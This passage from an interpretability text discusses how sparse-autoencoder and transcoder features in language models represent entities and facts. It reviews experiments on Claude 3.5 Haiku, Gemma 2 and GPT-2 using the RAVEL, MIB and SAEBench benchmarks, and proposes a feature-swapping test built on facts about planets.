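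The unknown-name feature is also active on "Michael Joordan", which a person would recognize as a misspelling of the basketball player's name. That suggests the feature responds to unfamiliar strings. But the extra letter may also change how the model splits the name into tokens and prevent it from recalling anything about Jordan, in which case the feature would correctly indicate that the model doesn't know the name. It would help to ask the model which sport Michael Joordan plays. If it answered "basketball" while the feature was active, the feature would be responding to the spelling.

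"12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men" differ only in the number, so the features can't be responding to "Angry" or "Men". Familiarity could still explain the difference, since one title appears often in the training text and the other hardly ever. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by whether the model could answer questions about them, but such names usually also appear more often in text. A description such as "the 1957 film about a jury in a murder trial" would better separate knowledge from familiarity, because it identifies a known film without using its title.

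Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known entities suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name was unfamiliar to the model, so nothing suppressed the "can't answer" features and the model declined to answer. When they forced the known-entity features on, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess, even though it lacked the fact it needed.

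They also asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named one he didn't write. Several of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model seems to have recognised the name and answered without knowing any of Karpathy's papers. It did know something about him, because it guessed a famous paper from his field, deep learning. These features may therefore track whether the model knows anything about a person, which takes more than familiarity with a name but less than knowing the answer.

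Strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the strengths of the interventions that did work had to be well above the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

A known-entity feature could be active on "Jupiter" and affect whether the model answers a question about Jupiter's moons. It would also be active on "San Francisco", so it can't contain the answer.

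### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In one example of a model using a feature, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas. The model could have worked out the state first, or it could have learned to produce "Austin" after "Dallas" and "capital".

The researchers traced which features contributed to the answer and grouped the ones with related meanings. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for "capital" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital. Together with the Texas features, these activated features that promote "Austin". The model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step one.

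The features come from a transcoder that only approximates the model, so the researchers checked this account on the model itself:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. The model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those for naming a capital but hardly affected the Texas features.
- Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

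They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements also changed the answer, but some needed a stronger intervention. In those cases the replacement wasn't a US state, which may be why it fitted less well with the rest of the computation.

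This is good evidence that the model uses its Texas features to answer the question, but it doesn't show that those features contain the fact that Austin is the capital. That fact could be in the connections that lead from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin", just as the fact that Dallas is in Texas could be in the connection between the Dallas and Texas features. That would fit Chalmers's point that standing knowledge is in the weights.

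A question about capitals also can't show whether the features represent Texas as a whole or only "the state whose capital is Austin", because the result would be the same either way. Distinguishing these would require making the same exchange in questions about the state's largest city, its neighbours and its governor. The J-lens experiment that exchanged France for China used several kinds of question, with mixed success.

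A medical example from the same paper resembles a description of Saturn that leaves out its name. The prompt was a question about which other symptom to check for in a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper right side. Features that are most active on the word "preeclampsia", the name of a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't contain the word. The model's answer was visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed these features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, which would fit a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

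Both examples come from the quarter or so of prompts on which the method worked well, so they show that a model can use features for unnamed things in this way, but not how often it does.

### Changing a city's country but not its continent

Researchers often use a benchmark called *RAVEL* (2024) to measure how well features separate one fact from another. It covers several kinds of entity. For cities, the facts are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The aim is to change a model's answer about one of these facts without changing its answers about the others.

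Suppose that the model is about to name the country Paris is in. The researchers first run it on a sentence about Tokyo and record the values of certain features at the name. They then put those values into the run about Paris. If the features carry the country and nothing else, the model should now say that Paris is in Japan but still say that it is in Europe and that people there speak French. The score averages the two requirements:

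score = (share of target answers that change correctly + share of other answers that stay the same) / 2

If the two cities differ in every respect, changing nothing scores 50 percent, because the target answers don't change but all the other answers correctly stay the same. Replacing the whole activation also scores 50 percent, because the target answers change as intended but so do all the others.

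Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) reported an early, discouraging result in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They tested four sets of SAEs on 40 cities with single-token names, all of which GPT-2 small could place in the right country and continent. For comparison, they also exchanged selected numbers in the residual stream without using an SAE. A third method, distributed alignment search, used the correct answers to learn directions for country and continent. The table shows the percentage scores at layer 5.

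| What the researchers exchanged | Changing the country | Changing the continent |
|---|---|---|
| Selected numbers of the residual stream | 73 | 72 |
| Features from OpenAI's SAE | 70 | 70 |
| Features from Bloom's SAE | 64 | 62 |
| Features from two SAEs by Apollo Research | 44 and 44 | 40 and 39 |
| Directions learned from the correct answers | 94 | 96 |

The learned directions show that GPT-2 small represents a city's country and continent separately, but the SAEs don't separate them in the same way. Even the scores in the 70s in this table may be worse than they look, because many pairs of cities are on the same continent. If half of the pairs were, exchanging the whole activation would score 75 percent for the country, because every country would change and half of the continents would still be correct.

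The GPT-2 planet features come from Bloom's SAEs, whose low scores are partly due to reconstruction error. At layer 1, replacing the activation with the SAE's approximation, without exchanging any features, left the model with only about half of its knowledge of the cities. The dictionary may never have captured some of the missing information, so the low score doesn't only reflect features that mix country with continent.

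A year later, *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, whose public SAEs are better. It also added language. These are the percentages of correct outcomes at the best layer for each method:

| What the researchers exchanged | Gemma 2: continent | Country | Language | Llama 3.1: continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
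| The whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Selected SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Selected numbers of the residual stream | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Directions learned from the correct answers | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |

SAE features scored one point higher than the residual stream's raw values in two columns and two to nine points lower in the other four. In Gemma 2, swapping selected features to change the country worked no better than swapping the whole activation. Even the learned directions did much worse in Gemma 2 than in GPT-2 small, although the two experiments used different cities and prompts.

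An SAE's score on RAVEL depends on its design. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran RAVEL and seven other tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. At the usual numbers of active features, Matryoshka SAEs, which have nested groups of features, did best on RAVEL, and the original ReLU design did worst. Learned directions scored 0.87, which serves as the ceiling.

Scores on RAVEL also rose when SAEs had more than 400 features active at once, well above the usual 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an SAE limited to a few active features has to combine several concepts in each one. If so, the limit that makes features easy to interpret may also make it harder to change one fact at a time.

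An accurate concept feature could fail the RAVEL test. A dictionary might have one feature for Paris and another for Tokyo, each active exactly when a text refers to its city. Swapping them would change the country, the continent and the language together, so the score would be low. A low score is therefore evidence against features for separate facts about a city, but not against features for the city itself.

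A high score can also mislead. Karvonen and colleagues note that steering a few important features may be enough to change an answer even if the concept is spread over many, so they added tests that switch features off. If the model still has the information after a small group of features is switched off, that group didn't contain all of it.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

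Philosophers have two main ways of deciding what an internal state represents. They can look at what causes the state, which Chalmers calls information, or at what the state then causes, which he calls use. Most feature labels rest on information, because they come from passages that activate the feature. Steering and ablation are tests of use. According to Chalmers, it is widely believed that neither information nor use is enough by itself.

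The passages that activate a feature may not reveal what the model uses it for. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps the model produce the final 5 when it adds 36 and 59. The feature responds to the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, but it is also active on tables of astronomical measurements and on citations of scientific journals. In one citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared, and adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. Someone who read only the passages might have labelled the feature "journal citations" without realizing that it helps the model add.

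Arad and colleagues distinguish features that mainly capture patterns in the input from features with an understandable effect on the output (discussed in Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*). Choosing features by the text that activates them can miss the ones that would change the output as desired. For example, a feature could be active on every mention of Jupiter but have little effect on the next word, while another with no obvious connection to planets could make the model write "Ganymede".

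In July 2026, Hoang and colleagues measured how much a feature's effect varies from one text to another. They used three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. The procedure from *SAEBench* selected features for changing a city's country: 12,900 in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE. These totals make a single feature for "country" unlikely, but they cover all the cities and countries in the data, so they don't show that Paris alone needs thousands of features.

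The researchers then removed one feature at a time and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Call the change in the i-th text Δᵢ. Averaging the similarity of every pair of changes shows how consistent the feature's effect is:

consistency = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ) over all pairs of different texts

If removing a feature always lowered only "planet", the feature's consistency would be 1. If removing it lowered only "Ganymede" after a question about moons and only "hydrogen" after a question about composition, the two changes would have a similarity of 0.

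Hoang and colleagues had enough texts to analyse 10,632 of the selected features. Only 25 of these features, about 0.2 percent, had an effect in one consistent direction. Effects that varied within a few directions were more common, at 14 percent of features in the ReLU SAE, 36 percent in the TopK SAE and 30 percent in the Matryoshka SAE. Most of the other features showed no clear pattern.

They also selected features from tasks whose answers depend on the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. The effects of these features were even more scattered, although the model clearly relied on them. In a task that required looking up which label the prompt gave to a pair of words, removing nine selected features from the TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent. Removing nine randomly chosen features that were similarly active left it at 93.6 percent on average. The researchers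 suggest that the effect of a copying feature has to change with the word being copied. None of the features selected for these tasks was also selected for countries.

These results are a problem for steering a model by adding one fixed direction, but less of a problem for the idea that features stand for things. A Jupiter feature that the model uses to answer questions should have different effects in different questions, because the answers differ. A feature that made "planet" more likely in every text would be more consistent, but closer to a word feature. Hoang and colleagues similarly note that removing a feature for France might favour "Japan" in one sentence and "Spanish" in another. Their measurements can't show how much of the scatter comes from such differences and how much from features with no clear role. The study also covers only one layer of a small model, with at most 64 texts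 per feature.

### What a planet version would need

If a feature carries knowledge about Jupiter, changing it should change the model's answers about Jupiter's moons or orbit. Making the model more likely to say the word "planet" or bring up planets isn't enough. Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge feature changed what Claude talked about, which is weaker evidence than a change from one correct answer to another.

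A planet test could use RAVEL's method. Researchers would ask the model about Jupiter, replace a feature's value with its value from a run about Saturn, and check several answers. The table shows what should happen in ideal cases.

| Question about Jupiter | Normal answer | Feature for the planet exchanged | Feature for its largest moon exchanged | Feature for the word "planet" strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
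| What is its largest moon? | Ganymede | Titan | Titan | Ganymede |
| How long is its orbit? | 12 years | 29 years | 12 years | 12 years |
| What is its place from the Sun? | Fifth | Sixth | Fifth | Fifth |

If researchers asked only the question about moons, a feature for the planet and a feature for the moon would give the same result. They can tell the two features apart by asking the other two questions. If Saturn has its own feature in the dictionary, researchers would have to switch it on as well as switch Jupiter's off.

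The answer may not change completely, so it helps to measure the scores of both candidates. *MIB* does this in another of its tests, using the difference between the score of the original answer and the score of the replacement. Here that would be

shift = change in (score of "Titan" − score of "Ganymede")

A feature that only raises "planet" would leave this difference at about zero, as would an astronomy feature that raised the names of all moons equally.

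A feature for the name "Saturn" could still pass this test, because inserting the name might be enough for later layers to retrieve Titan. Researchers could rule this out by taking the replacement value from the end of a description, such as "the ringed giant", where a feature for the name should be inactive. They could also take the value from a sentence about a Saturn car. If the value from the car sentence also led the model to answer "Titan", the feature would be carrying the name, and later layers would be connecting it to the planet.

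Switching a feature off is a useful additional test, but it would mean little if the answer didn't change. Facts often draw on many neurons at once, so the model might still answer "Ganymede" using the others. Pushing a feature very strongly has the opposite problem, since it can produce effects that the feature never has in ordinary use. Using values recorded in a real run about Saturn keeps the feature within its normal range.

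The main difficulty is the small number of planets. Mercury and Venus have no moons, which leaves six planets and 30 ways to replace one with another, compared with 1,600 pairings of the 40 cities in GPT-2 small. More wordings of each question would help show whether a result depends on the phrasing, but they wouldn't add planets. Choosing the features using some planets and testing them on the others would be safer, because features couldn't then pass the test just by making "Titan" follow "Saturn".
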